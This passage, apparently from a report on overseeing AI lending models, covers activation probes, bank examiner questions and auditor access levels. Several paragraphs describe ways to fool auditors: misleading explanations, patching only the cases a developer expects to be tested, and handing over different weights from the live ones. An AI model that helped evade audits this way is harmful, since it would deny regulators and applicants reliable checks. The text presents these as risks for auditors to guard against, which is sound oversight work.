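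The probes' overall accuracy hardly moved, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. That is more reassuring to a supervisor than to an applicant whose verdict changed. With one combination of model and number format, many activations were too large to store, so a probe had no usable input. A firm should record the number format and other settings, and save each verdict when the decision is made, because a court's expert who reruns the model might get a different one.

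Running a probe on a busy system takes extra engineering. The computer may process parts of many requests in a single pass, so the software has to match each set of activations to the right request. Otherwise, one applicant's activations could end up in another's record. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that does this matching. The software also lets a firm choose whether to stop a request or let it through if a probe fails. A lender should record that choice too.

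Before paying for any of this, a lender should check that activations add something to what the visible text provides. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets up a suitable test, which compares three monitors: one that uses activations, one that uses only the visible text, and one that uses both. If the text-only monitor predicts problems equally well, the lender can use that one and keep it when changing models.

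### What examiners ask

Bank examiners now routinely ask about AI, though not specifically about latent features. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve raise AI, including its use in lending, in every routine examination, so far mainly to gather facts. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, so these questions could reach most of them.

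The law firm Lowenstein (2026) expects examiners to work through lists of controls, as they already do for computer security. Examiners would ask where a bank has implemented each control, who owns it and what test evidence exists. Lowenstein warns that "narrative explanations will not suffice". This is a forecast by a firm that advises banks, but it fits the OCC framework for generative and agentic models, which groups testing, documentation and internal audit as sources of evidence that controls still work.

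A bank could answer all of Lowenstein's questions with the sample entry, because the entry includes an owner, a test result and a planned response. The bank could also answer them without mentioning a latent feature, for example by describing its checks on inputs and decline rates.

### Who can check the claim

An outsider's access to the model determines how much of the entry they can verify. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, which would apply to h1 as follows.

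| Access | What the auditor has | What they can check about h1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit applications and see the results | That missed payments count more against people who use more of their limit |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as activations | Also the test cases and firing rate, if the numbers include h1 |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to change them | Also the formula and the ablation result |
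| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data and internal test results | Who approved the entry, what they knew and which tests they left out |

An auditor can have outside-the-box access in addition to any of the other levels. An auditor with the weights but no documents could confirm that removing h1 reverses 80 declines, but could not tell whether the lender had reported all its tests.

The auditor could not confirm that h1 exists with black-box access alone, because a network without it can give the same results. A firm can also make a model's explanations misleading in ways that are hard to detect from outside. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows which cases the auditor will test can correct the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

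*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for testing from outside. It calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that this access carries less risk than stronger forms and shows how the system behaves. Black-box access may be enough to answer many questions about an applicant's reasons.

Vendors often object that an auditor could leak their model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on the developer's premises under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. An auditor could also develop tests on a mock model and have the vendor run them on the real one. Checking a single entry may not require the whole model. Casper and colleagues think sharing a small subset of the weights is unlikely to create a serious security risk, and the formula for h1 has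 only two nonzero weights and a bias.

An auditor who receives the weights should still test the live system, because the firm could hand over different weights from the ones it uses. The auditor can submit the same few hundred applications to the live system and the supplied model, then compare the risk scores. For a small scoring model, the scores should match almost exactly. For a language model, the auditor would have to allow for the numerical variation that Khatri measured, so a small difference between the two models could go unnoticed.
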